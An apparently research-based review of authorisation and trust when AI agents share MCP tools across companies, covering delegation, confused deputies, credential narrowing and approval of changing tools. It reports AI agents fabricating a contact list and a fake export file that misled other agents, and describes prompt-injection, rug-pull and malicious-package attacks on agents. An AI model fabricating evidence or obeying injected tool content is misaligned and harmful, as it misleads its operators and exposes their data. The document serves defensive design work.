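When the purchasing agent connects to the tariff server, each side verifies the other's credential. As part of this check, each side signs a fresh challenge, a new value that prevents an attacker from reusing a recorded answer. Each later call carries a record of who started the task, which agents passed it on, how risky it is and how sensitive the data are. A policy engine compares this record with the rules for the tool, then permits the call, refuses it or permits it with conditions, such as hiding personal data in the result.

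Tool definitions also include an "allowed delegators" field, which limits who may reach the tool through an agent. In the paper's example, a sales-data tool accepts requests only on behalf of analysts at one company, or from one named reporting agent. The tariff tool's publisher could use this field to limit access to the shipping firm's staff. The purchasing agent's call would then fail, even if the freight agent had recommended the tool.

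Both proposals let an organisation control who may use a tool, but neither has a permission for recommending one to an outsider. Hou and colleagues come closer, because their registry records each agent's functions and limits. If the shipping firm registered its agent for price quotes only, the retailer could treat a tool offer as outside the agent's role. The retailer would need access to the entry and a rule for interpreting it. The two firms would also need a common registry, or registries that recognise each other's credentials. Narajala and colleagues avoid that difficulty by designing mainly for a single enterprise.

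The evidence for Secure MCP is a worked example and a table that matches 26 risks to parts of the design. Hou and colleagues do not report how often attacks succeed with and without Secure MCP. Some of the matches also seem to overstate the protection the design provides. For example, the proposed remedy for descriptions that manipulate a model into choosing a particular tool is to verify that the description is signed and authentic, but a dishonest publisher's own description would pass that check.

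### Who can give permission in different settings

Whether a registry can settle the matter depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by the rules that all the agents share. Applied to the tariff tool, they look like this:

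| Setting | Who can permit the freight agent to offer the tool | What the retailer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| One operator: the retailer runs both agents | The retailer | Its own registry and policies |
| Federation: both firms belong to a trading platform with shared rules | The shipping firm, within the platform's rules | The platform's identity records and terms |
| Open internet: the firms share no rules | The shipping firm, for its own agent only | Only what it can verify for itself |

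In all three settings, the retailer still decides whether its own agent may accept the tool. The shipping firm can authorise the offer, but it cannot give permissions on the retailer's systems.

A company can easily misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with a human supplier changes as soon as the supplier uses an agent, because the company does not govern that agent. The retailer's internal registry, however good, does not record what the shipping firm allows.

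A federation can fill this gap by linking each agent to a responsible organisation and setting rules for what the agent may offer. Its members also have to agree on what the terms in their shared data mean. Reid and colleagues point out that two firms can use a field such as "authorised" in different senses even when their data formats match. The shipping firm might mean that its agent may mention the tool, while the retailer takes it to mean that the shipping firm guarantees the results.

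Permission can also change during a task. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with a spending limit of $20,000 that negotiates for several days. Its operator lowers the limit to $10,000 during the talks. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it agrees to a price above the new limit. The shipping firm might likewise withdraw its agent's permission to offer the tariff tool after the conversation has begun. The retailer should therefore check that permission at first contact and again when it accepts the tool.

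A link can also lead out of the federation. Even if the freight agent is a member in good standing, the platform's rules may not apply to a server it links to elsewhere on the internet. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure substrate escape. They cite a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used injected instructions to make an agent open a new chat channel and accept an attacker's messages over Telegram. They recommend letting an agent connect only to approved services and treating any address from another party as information rather than as an instruction to connect.

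Reid and colleagues recommend distrust as the default on the open internet. The shipping firm can still publish a signed statement that its freight agent may offer the tariff tool, and a retailer that knows the firm's key can check it. But the two companies share no authority that could settle a dispute, or vouch for one to the other if they have never dealt with each other.

### Whether trust in an agent carries over to a tool

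Even after a retailer has confirmed the freight agent's identity and authority, trusting a tool because the agent vouches for it depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail. People reason this way about colleagues all the time, often with good results.

The retailer may have good reason to trust an agent with one task but not another. Years of accurate freight quotes are good evidence that the next quote will be accurate, but weak evidence that the agent can judge software. An attacker may also have taken over the agent since it gave those quotes, as in the AgentWorm experiments.

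An agent may vouch for a tool without having any evidence about it. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Although no attacker was involved and people repeatedly told them the list did not exist, four agents spent four days looking for it. A freight agent could likewise recommend a tool because another agent mentioned it, and that agent may never have used it.

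The final step, "so I may trust the tool", assumes that a tool safe for the shipping firm is also safe for the retailer. The freight agent may have tested the tool on a machine with no supplier contracts to leak, alongside different tools, or in an earlier version.

A recommendation can still be useful evidence. Its value depends on how much less often the agent recommends harmful tools than harmless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the available tools are harmful, and that the freight agent's tests lead it to recommend 90% of the harmless tools but only 30% of the harmful ones. The chance that a recommended tool is harmful is then

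(0.02 × 0.3) / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.7%.

If the agent recommends tools without testing them, it is as likely to pick any given harmful tool as any given safe one, so the chance that a recommended tool is harmful stays at 2%. If an attacker controls the agent and uses it to spread harmful tools, that chance could be close to 100%. The retailer usually doesn't know which kind of agent it is dealing with.

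If a second agent judged the tool independently and also recommended it, the chance of harm would fall from 0.7% to about 0.2%, using the same figures. But agents often run on similar models and may make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. It found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study did not test judgements about tools, but it is a reason not to count two agents' recommendations as two independent checks.

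The receiving model may not examine the argument at all. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor that agents tend to assume other agents' requests are properly authorised. They attribute this to training, which generally does not teach models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. An agent that obeys such a request without checking its authorisation can become a confused deputy.

They do not give a measured rate for this tendency. The experiments they cite are on a related one, conformity, and are only indirect evidence, because changing an answer in a discussion is different from installing a tool on request. Weng and colleagues found that a range of leading models shifted substantially towards other agents' answers. Zhu and colleagues found that a model's tendency to conform was strongly related to its confidence in its first answer. The AgentWorm trials are closer to the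 freight agent's case, but they did not include the same request from a person, so they cannot show whether models obey other agents more readily than they obey people.

Reid and colleagues recommend that systems check each sensitive action against current permissions and never treat another agent's output as proof of authorisation. In the retailer's case, the host program should make this check rather than the model that reads the recommendation, because the message can influence that model.

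### The case for and against reputation scores

A reputation score gives others a summary of how an agent has behaved in past dealings. It is most attractive when the parties have no shared employer or long-standing contract. If the shipping firm expects years of business through a trading platform, a bad score could cost it more than it would gain from one dishonest recommendation. A score can also warn the retailer that an agent has offered faulty tools to others, which the retailer could not learn from a signed card.

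This incentive depends on an agent keeping the same identity. Reid and colleagues note that it can otherwise return under a new name and leave its bad record behind. Attaching the score to the operator would help, because the shipping firm could not erase its history by starting a new agent. A dishonest operator could still register a new company, so the platform would have to make that slow or expensive.

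An attacker can also exploit a good record. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over time and then cheats when the stakes are highest. For example, an agent could recommend twenty harmless tools to earn a high score and then recommend one that copies supplier contracts. An attacker who takes over an honest agent also gains its score.

Attackers may also be able to manipulate the ratings. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to inject instructions into the agents that read the posts. Such instructions can direct an agent to upvote a post or follow an account. If a platform calculates reputation from such votes, compromised agents could raise the attacker's score while appearing to be independent users.

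Scores work best where a platform controls who may join, links each agent to a known organisation and counts only ratings from completed transactions. Even there, a score describes only the freight agent's past conduct, not the file it is offering now. The retailer could use a high score as a reason to review the tariff tool sooner, but not to skip the review.

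## Access rights that pass with a shared tool

Many tools need access to data, so a retailer that accepts the tariff tool may also have to deal with access rights. Suppose the tool gives better answers when it can read how customs officers classified earlier shipments of similar goods. A customs data service holds those records, and the freight agent's account can read and write them for every country. The purchasing agent has no account, so it has to borrow part of the freight agent's access to use the tool fully.

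### Delegation and attenuation

Delegation means passing some of one's own authority to another party. Attenuation is the rule that this authority may shrink but never grow as it is passed on. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that without this rule, an agent at the end of a chain of delegation could accumulate abilities that the person at the start never authorised.

A service can enforce attenuation by allowing only what every grant in the chain allows. In the example, the freight agent gives the purchasing agent read access to the Vietnam and Thailand records for one hour. The purchasing agent then has a smaller agent fill in the customs forms, and limits that agent to the Vietnam records.

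| Grant | Actions | Countries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freight agent's own right | Read, write | All | While the contract lasts |
| Freight agent to purchasing agent | Read | Vietnam, Thailand | 14:00 to 15:00 |
| Purchasing agent to form-filling agent | No further limit | Vietnam | No further limit |
| Effective right of the form-filling agent | Read | Vietnam | 14:00 to 15:00 |

The purchasing agent set no limit on actions or time, but the earlier limits still apply. If it had tried to grant "read and write, Vietnam and China, until midnight", the effective right would be the same, because the purchasing agent never had the right to write, to read Chinese records or to read anything after 15:00. The shipping firm therefore does not have to trust the purchasing agent to set sensible limits. However, whatever checks the final request must take every grant in the chain into account.

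The rule limits requests but not what happens to the answers. In its one hour, the form-filling agent could copy every Vietnamese record and keep the copies.

The rule also applies to one chain at a time. If the retailer later opens its own account with the customs service, the purchasing agent will hold two sets of rights, and there must be a way to choose which set each request uses.

### The confused deputy

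A program that has access rights from two sources can use the wrong ones. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

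Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse the billing file by name, but its directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and the system, with no way to specify which it was using for each file.

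The tariff tool can fail in the same way. It runs on the shipping firm's server and logs in to the customs service with the shipping firm's credential, which covers the records of all the firm's clients. The purchasing agent might enter the number of a rival importer's record, either through a typing error or because an attacker planted text instructing it to. The customs service confirms that the shipping firm may read the record, so the tool returns the rival's suppliers and prices to the retailer.

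If the service had applied the intersection rule, it would have refused the request, because the retailer itself has no right to the rival's records. But the service received only the shipping firm's credential and no information about the retailer. In a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Karp notes that many services work like this. The service's own login is the only credential available, so it needs permission to read anything any user might ask for.

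Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for a file that the user may write to, instead of a file name. The compiler would use that capability for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. Tymshare first tried a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

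For the tariff tool, the retailer would send a credential for its own records with each lookup, and the tool would use that credential to fetch those records. The tool would use the shipping firm's credential only for the firm's files, such as a usage log. The software around the model, rather than the model, should decide which credential goes with which request.

The login process can also produce a confused deputy. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on proxy servers, which are MCP servers that connect many clients to another company's service. If the tariff server were such a proxy, the attack would work as follows.

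1. An employee of the retailer logs in through the tariff server and approves its access to the customs service. The customs service stores a cookie, a small piece of data, in the employee's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client program with the tariff server and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send login codes. The attacker then sends the employee a link.
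3. The employee clicks. The tariff server uses the same ID at the customs service for all its clients, so the customs service finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
4. The tariff server sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for an access token and can now use the customs service as the employee.

To prevent this, the tariff server must ask for the employee's consent separately for each client program, before it contacts the customs service.

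### Three ways to hand over a credential

The freight agent could give the purchasing agent its own token, obtain a narrower one for it, or use a credential that the freight agent can narrow by itself.

**Forwarding the token.** If the freight agent copies its token into a message, the purchasing agent can read and write records for every country until the token expires. The freight agent can ask it to read records for only two countries, but nothing enforces the request. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures suggesting that many organisations give individual agents few access rights of their own that could be narrowed: 45.6% run their agents on shared API keys, which work like one password for several programs, and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

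Model Context Protocol forbids a related shortcut called token passthrough, in which a tool server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it to that service. This bypasses safeguards such as request limits, muddles the logs, and lets a thief use the server as a relay for a stolen token. The ban does not cover the freight agent's message, because the purchasing agent would present the token to the service it was meant for, and the token would pass the check.

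**Exchanging the token.** The freight agent can instead send its token to an authorisation server, which issues tokens for the customs service, and request a read-only token for the purchasing agent that covers two countries and lasts one hour. The server checks that these limits fit within the old token and issues the new one. The purchasing agent repeats the step to get a token for Vietnam alone. The server can refuse or log each exchange, and the new token can include a field that identifies the agent and the party it acts for.

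The drawback is that the authorisation server must be reachable at every step and must have a record of both firms' agents or some way to check them. OAuth, the most widely used standard for issuing access tokens, handles one step of delegation well. Otsuka and colleagues found that it lacks a way to chain several steps, and that no deployed standard verifies such chains.

When a tool server calls another service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) already requires it to use a separate token, issued by that service's authorisation server. The second token does not have to be narrower than the first, so Hardy's problem can still occur. A tariff server could check the retailer's token correctly and then query the customs service with the shipping firm's full rights.

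**Narrowing the credential offline.** Macaroons are credentials to which any holder can add limits, called caveats, without contacting the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built them from HMAC, a function that takes a key and a text and produces a short value that nobody can practically compute without the key. The customs service picks a secret key K and gives the freight agent a macaroon with an identifier and the value s₀. Each caveat then produces a new value, with the previous value as the key:

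s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "Vietnam or Thailand")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 15:00")

The freight agent sends the purchasing agent the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, but not the earlier values. The purchasing agent adds its own limit by computing s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "Vietnam") and passes on s₄ in place of s₃. The form-filling agent cannot remove the last caveat, because it would need s₃ and cannot compute it from s₄. When it makes a request, the customs service uses K to recompute the chain, compares the result with s₄, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

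Every caveat on a macaroon must hold, so the access it grants is automatically limited to what all the caveats allow. Madden (2024) describes a way to combine macaroons with OAuth in which a token with several expiry times expires at the earliest one.

The same design has drawbacks. Only someone with K can check a macaroon, so the purchasing agent cannot tell whether the one it received is genuine until it tries to use it. Any holder can add any caveat, so the list does not show who added each one. A thief can use a stolen macaroon unless a caveat ties it to a particular key. Birgisson and colleagues wanted something as lightweight and easy to deploy as a web cookie, because earlier flexible credentials had proved too complicated to adopt. Ten years later, Madden still listed the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

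| | Forwarded token | Exchanged token | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the issuer at each handover | No | Yes | No |
| Can the sharing agent narrow the right? | No | Yes, if the issuer supports it | Yes, by limits the service can check |
| Does the issuer learn of the handover? | No | Yes | Not from the caveats alone |

Token exchange seems the better choice for two companies that may later argue about who read which record, because it leaves a log with the issuer. Macaroons suit an agent that splits its work among many short-lived helpers and would otherwise need a new token for each.

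### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

A March 2025 revision gave MCP its first comprehensive authorisation framework, based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under that version, a tool server might have to issue tokens and handle logins itself.

The June 2025 revision removed this burden. Parecki (2025) explains that a separate authorisation server now does both jobs, and that the client finds it through a file the tool server publishes. The publisher of a small tariff tool can therefore use an existing login system. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for that revision, clients must also name the server for which they want a token. If the authorisation server supports this feature, a token for the tariff server works only there, so a malicious tariff server cannot use the retailer's token to log in to the retailer's warehouse system.

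MCP's November 2025 revision made it easier to start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) also recommends a new way for clients to register. The client publishes a description of itself online and gives the authorisation server the web address, where the server reads it. This suits tools that agents share at runtime, because a client and an authorisation server often connect for the first time during a task.

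The fifth release of the specification came out on July 28, 2026, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) notes. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists six changes to authorisation in it. Two of them matter most when an agent deals with many servers:

- **The client checks who issued a login code.** An agent may log in through several authorisation servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to start a login with the attacker's server while an honest server issues the code. The client then sends the honest server's code to the attacker. Under the new rule, the client records which server it expects and compares that with the issuer's name in the response before it sends the code anywhere.
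- **Login details stay with one issuer.** The credentials that a client receives when it registers with one authorisation server are no longer valid for use with another. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to register again if a tool moves to a different authorisation server.

The first check is still incomplete because authorisation servers "should" include their name in the response but do not have to. If the name is missing and the server has never announced that it would send one, the client proceeds as before. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a later revision is expected to make the name compulsory. The other four changes deal with the type of client, long-lived logins, finding the right metadata file, and what happens when a client needs more permissions.

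On this last point, MCP works in the opposite direction to attenuation. Suppose the purchasing agent has a token to read duty rates, and the tariff server replies that the next operation also requires permission to read shipment records. The client should request a new token that combines the old and new permissions. This does not breach attenuation, because the authorisation server has to approve the larger token and the agent is not passing it on. But the token tends to gain permissions over a long task, and the tariff server sets how much each operation requires. If the server does not specify what it needs at the first login, the client requests every permission that the server lists as supported.

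In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) judges that the six changes clarify how established OAuth practice applies to MCP and introduce no fundamentally new authorisation concepts. That seems right, and it explains why none of the changelogs adds a way for the freight agent to pass a narrower right to the purchasing agent and for the tariff server to verify the chain. The rules have become stricter only about the relationship between one client, one tool server and one authorisation server. Authorisation also remains optional in MCP, so a server that requires no login can still conform.

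### Who holds authority and where the request came from

Even a credential limited to exactly the right permissions shows only that its holder may do something. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the software should also take into account where the idea for the action came from. They describe two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the human user through the operator and its agents to the tool. The provenance graph records where each piece of content came from and where it may go.

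Suppose the retailer's buyer has authorised the purchasing agent to read supplier contracts and email them to the company's lawyers and freight partners. The tariff tool returns a duty rate with a note that the agent should email the mug factory's contract to the shipping firm to confirm the origin of the goods. The delegation graph shows no problem, since the agent is allowed to read the contract and email the shipping firm. The provenance graph shows that the instruction came from a tool's output, and nobody gave the tool the authority to direct the agent. The email should therefore wait until someone with that authority approves it.

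Tools appear in both graphs, because an agent needs permission to call a tool and then reads whatever the tool returns. Surapani and colleagues therefore describe prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted content gains the user's authority. On this view, better-behaved models would help, but the host program would still have to check each call against both graphs.

This is hard to do in practice. The host program can record everything the model read before it proposed a call, but not which sentence caused the call. It must therefore still either miss some attacks or block some legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues also point out that existing mechanisms rarely limit the combined effect of a series of permitted actions.

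*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines authorisation drift as a series of calls that are each allowed but together go beyond what the user authorised. In its example, a user asks an assistant to find free meeting times in a calendar. The assistant also has standing access to email and messaging. It searches the user's email for context, infers a conflict and messages someone to reschedule.

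Their guard checks each call before it reaches the tool, and allows it only if four conditions hold:

1. The ordinary access rules permit the call.
2. Every file or record that the call uses appears in the user's original grant or in the verified output of an earlier approved step.
3. The call is either a valid first step under the grant or follows from an approved step in the same session.
4. The call is no more permissive than the authority left over from that point, in its action, its data, its purpose, any further delegation and any other conditions.

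This applies attenuation to each step of a task as well as to each agent in a chain. The guard uses facts the host program observes and ignores the model's explanation of why a call is justified. A blocked call cannot support later ones.

The researchers tested the guard on 1,248 workflows, of which it should have blocked 1,008. It missed none, while the best simpler method missed 509. They built these workflows from templates of the kinds of drift they set out to catch, so this result is not very surprising. On plans that a language model wrote, the guard caught 92.8% of the violations and the best simpler method caught 68.8%, counting only plans the researchers could classify with high confidence. In a test with a real MCP file server, the guard added less than a millisecond to at least 99% of checks.

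Two of the guard's assumptions would cause problems for a tool from another company. The guard relies on a trusted description of what each tool does, and if the tariff tool's publisher wrote that description, the retailer would have to review it first. The prototype also blocks any call that depends on the results of two or more earlier steps, so it would probably stop a purchasing agent from adding a duty rate to a freight quote and sending the total to the buyer. The guard also does not detect whether the original grant was too broad.

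### Whether credentials should survive a new tool

Suppose the shipping firm gave a purchasing agent access to its customs records when the agent could only compare prices and place orders. Ten minutes later, the agent installs a skill that publishes web pages. Its credential for the customs records has not changed, but it can now leak them in a way it couldn't when the firm granted access. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this silent capability escalation and argues that a credential should stop working as soon as its holder's tools change.

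There is a good case for this. Tools can be harmless separately and dangerous together, so approval of one set of tools is weak evidence that a larger set is safe. This also gives the shipping firm some protection against tools it would otherwise never hear about. But most new tools probably do not make a given credential more dangerous, and an agent that loses all its access whenever it adds a currency converter gains little from finding tools while it works. People who have to approve every small change may also start approving them without looking.

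Zhou firmly favors cancelling. The proposal extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use to prove their identity. A capability-bound certificate names the agent, its model, its public key and the issuer, and it includes a hash of the agent's complete tool set. To compute this hash, the issuer lists each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions in a standard form and applies SHA-256 to the list. The agent's memories and conversations are not on the list, so they can change without affecting the hash.

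The certificate also sets limits on the agent, which the agent cannot loosen when it certifies another. The new agent's highest level of access and maximum request rate may not exceed those of its issuer, and its permitted models must be a subset of the issuer's. The number of further delegations allowed must fall by at least one each time, so every chain ends. An agent can certify other agents but not people or companies.

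When an agent asks to use a credential, the verifier goes through four steps.

1. **Chain.** It checks that the chain of certificates starts with a trusted issuer, that every signature is valid, and that the limits tighten at each step.
2. **Tools.** It hashes the agent's current tool set and refuses access if the result differs from the hash in the certificate.
3. **Limits.** It checks that the credential is not more sensitive than the agent's certificate allows.
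4. **Revocation.** It checks that nobody has withdrawn the certificate.

By Zhou's definition, the verifier must refuse a certificate whose limits are *not* within those of its issuer. At least one text version of the pseudocode is missing the "not" in the first step, and code that followed it literally would refuse exactly the chains that the definition permits.

The basic version of the check takes about 97 microseconds, but the verifier has to see the agent's full list of tools. A retailer may not want to show that list to a shipping firm that also works for its rivals. A second version uses more elaborate cryptography to prove that the certificate meets certain conditions without revealing all of it, and takes 13.8 milliseconds. Both times are short compared with a typical call to a language model. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, the complete system, which also records and verifies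 what agents do, added less than 0.02% to the running time. It detected all seven attacks in those tests as they happened and raised no false alarms. Zhou, the only author, works for Genupixel Technology and chose the attacks, so these results show that the design does what it was built to do. They are weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who studies the design and looks for a way around it.

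Under this definition, the list contains a hash of a tool's source code if that code is public. For a closed tool, it contains only a hash of the tool's public details, such as its name, version and input format. If the tariff tool runs on the shipping firm's server and its code is secret, the firm can therefore rewrite the code without affecting the retailer's certificate.

The 97 microseconds also exclude the slowest part of the scheme, renewing the certificate. Zhou requires a person or an organisation to reauthorise the agent explicitly after any change to its tools. Because the list includes version numbers and code hashes, a routine bug fix counts as a change, just like a new tool. If the retailer's reviewer takes two hours to respond, the purchasing agent loses its certified access for that time, including access to data unrelated to tariffs. The retailer could automate approvals for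 low-risk tools, but each certificate would then be only as trustworthy as the automatic review behind it. A less drastic design would suspend only the credentials that the new tool makes more dangerous. The agent would keep its access to duty rates while a person decided whether it should still read supplier contracts.

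## When a changed tool still counts as the approved tool

Suppose the retailer reviews and approves the tariff tool in March. By June the tool has changed, and the purchasing agent is about to use it again. Whether the March approval still holds depends on what the retailer approved, which could be the tool's name, its definition, its file, the file together with everything it depends on, or the tool's behavior.

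Five changes show how much these answers differ:

- The publisher releases new code under the same name.
- The tool's own file stays the same, but a package that it loads has a new version.
- A skill sends the agent to a web page for instructions, and someone rewrites the page.
- The shipping firm rewrites the code on its server and leaves the tool definition alone.
- Someone else gains control of the publisher's account.

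The table shows whether the retailer would notice each change by comparing the tool with what it approved.

| Change | Name | Definition | File | File and dependencies | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code, same name | No | Only if the definition changes too | Yes | Yes | If a test triggers it |
| New version of a dependency | No | No | Only if the file contains the dependency | Yes | If a test triggers it |
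| New text behind a link | No | No | No | If the record includes the page's text | If a test triggers it |
| New code on a remote server | No | Only if the definition changes too | There is no file to check | Only with proof of what the server runs | If a test triggers it |
| New owner of the account | No | Only if the signing key changes | Not until the file changes | Not until a recorded item changes | Not until the behaviour changes |

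### Approving a name

A project in the coding assistant Cursor can contain a file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor used to ask the user to approve a server when it first appeared, and then trust any later entry with the same name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that someone with write access to a shared project could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor would then run the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project.

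The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released an update on July 29. When they tested the new version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new request for approval. The approval now covers the text of the entry, which is better than covering only its name, but it still doesn't cover the tool itself. If the command in the entry runs the latest version of a package, the package can change while the entry stays the same.

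### Approving a signed definition

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the client software in host programs does not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) had already proposed a remedy, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which extends MCP so that each approval covers one signed version of a definition.

1. The publisher writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. It signs the whole definition with its private key.
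2. The retailer's software checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If the signature is missing or wrong, the software can hide the tool, show a warning or block it.
3. The software asks a person at the retailer to approve the tool. It then stores the version number, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
4. When the tool next appears, the software compares it with the stored approval. It asks again if the version number is higher, or if the number is the same but the hash differs. If the version number is lower, the retailer's own policy decides.

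The definition can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the replies it gives. A publisher who changes the contract then has to issue a new version, even if the description given to the model stays the same.

ETDI would catch the clean description that later gains a line about supplier contracts, but it does not catch new code behind an unchanged definition. In one of the paper's own examples, a tool called Daily Wallpaper has permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its provider alters the code on the server to make the tool also search the user's documents for financial files, and keeps the version number at 1.0. The description and the API contract can both stay the same, since the contract describes only the tool's inputs and outputs, and every hash that the user's software stored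 would still match.

ETDI requires a new version whenever a tool's functionality changes, but a dishonest publisher can ignore this rule. Bhatt and colleagues add a second layer, a policy engine that checks each action against the tool's permissions. The engine could block the document search if every attempt to open a file goes through it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing this would require certifying the software on both sides.

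They also list practical obstacles, including managing keys, delays from remote policy checks and the difficulty of explaining each change to users. They have published code to show that the design is feasible, but report no tests of how many attacks it stops.

### Approving a file

A hash of the tool's file covers the code as well as the description. In a 2025 case involving an email tool, a harmful change needed very little code.

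The package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Its developer had copied code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The assistants still sent the messages and correctly reported doing so.

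The Hacker News (2025) dates the release to September 17, 2025, and reports that the developer later deleted the package from npm. Koi points out that deletion does not remove copies already installed, and those went on forwarding mail.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were affected. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before removal at just over 1,643, only slightly more than Koi's figure for one week. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many organisations use a package.

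Approving the tool by name would have let version 1.0.16 through. Checking its definition would probably have let it through too, because Koi found no other change in that version. Comparing its hash with a stored hash of version 1.0.15 would have shown that the file had changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

Many systems identify an approved tool by its publisher's key instead of a file's hash. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a set-up in which the host program stores this key and accepts every later release that carries a valid signature. This blocks releases signed by anyone else, but it in effect approves in advance whatever the publisher signs. The host would therefore accept a release in which the publisher had added a hidden routine or moved to a compromised version of a dependency.

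### Approving a tool with its dependencies

A tool's file is often only part of the tool. A script may load packages when it runs, and a skill may call a second skill or send the agent to a web page.

In June 2026 the security company AIR used a web page to demonstrate the problem. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the case from AIR's report and the public record on GitHub. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage and presented it as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. In the skill's instructions, AIR directed the agent to follow the Stitch documentation at a web address that AIR owned. The address at first led to Google's genuine documentation.

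The maintainers of a skill collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub accepted the skill after a few days, and AIR promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but it ran with the agent's access and could have done far more.

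AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The method is better established, because the reviewed file is public and other researchers have shown that scanners miss content behind a link. Hoppe observes that an honest author could have written the same file, since new software often does need the latest documentation. The only problem was the address. A hash of the file would have matched before and after the switch.

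In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe ClosureBound, a design that ties an approval to everything a skill uses. Their main example is a payment skill that a user has authorised to make one payment to one supplier. The skill's own folder stays the same, but a helper skill it calls moves from version 2.1 to 2.2, and the new version changes the recipient. ClosureBound is meant to stop the old approval from covering the payment skill once its helper has changed.

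1. Starting from the skill, the software follows each reference to other files, skills, packages, tools, models and services. It records each item's type, location and version, with a hash of its contents or of its published contract.
2. It also records how the items connect. A plain list could not distinguish a skill that runs a package inside a sandboxed helper from one that runs the same package directly.
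3. It combines all the records into a single hash.
4. The approval names this hash and sets an upper limit on what the skill may do, such as the recipient and the largest amount of a payment.
5. Immediately before an action takes lasting effect, the software repeats the search and computes the hash again. If the result differs, or if it cannot establish the exact version of an item that matters, it refuses or asks for a new approval.

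Leaving out the special treatment of loops, and writing H for the hash function, the calculation in the third step is

h(v) = H(record of item v)
h(u→v) = H(type of connection, h(u), h(v), evidence for the connection)
ρ = H(h(skill), all item hashes in sorted order, all connection hashes in sorted order)

If the helper moves to version 2.2, its record changes, and so do its hash and ρ. Sorting keeps ρ the same when the software finds the same items in a different order. The limit in the fourth step applies however the agent carries out the action. A payment through a web browser must meet the same conditions as one through the payment tool, and the software blocks any command whose effect it can't determine.

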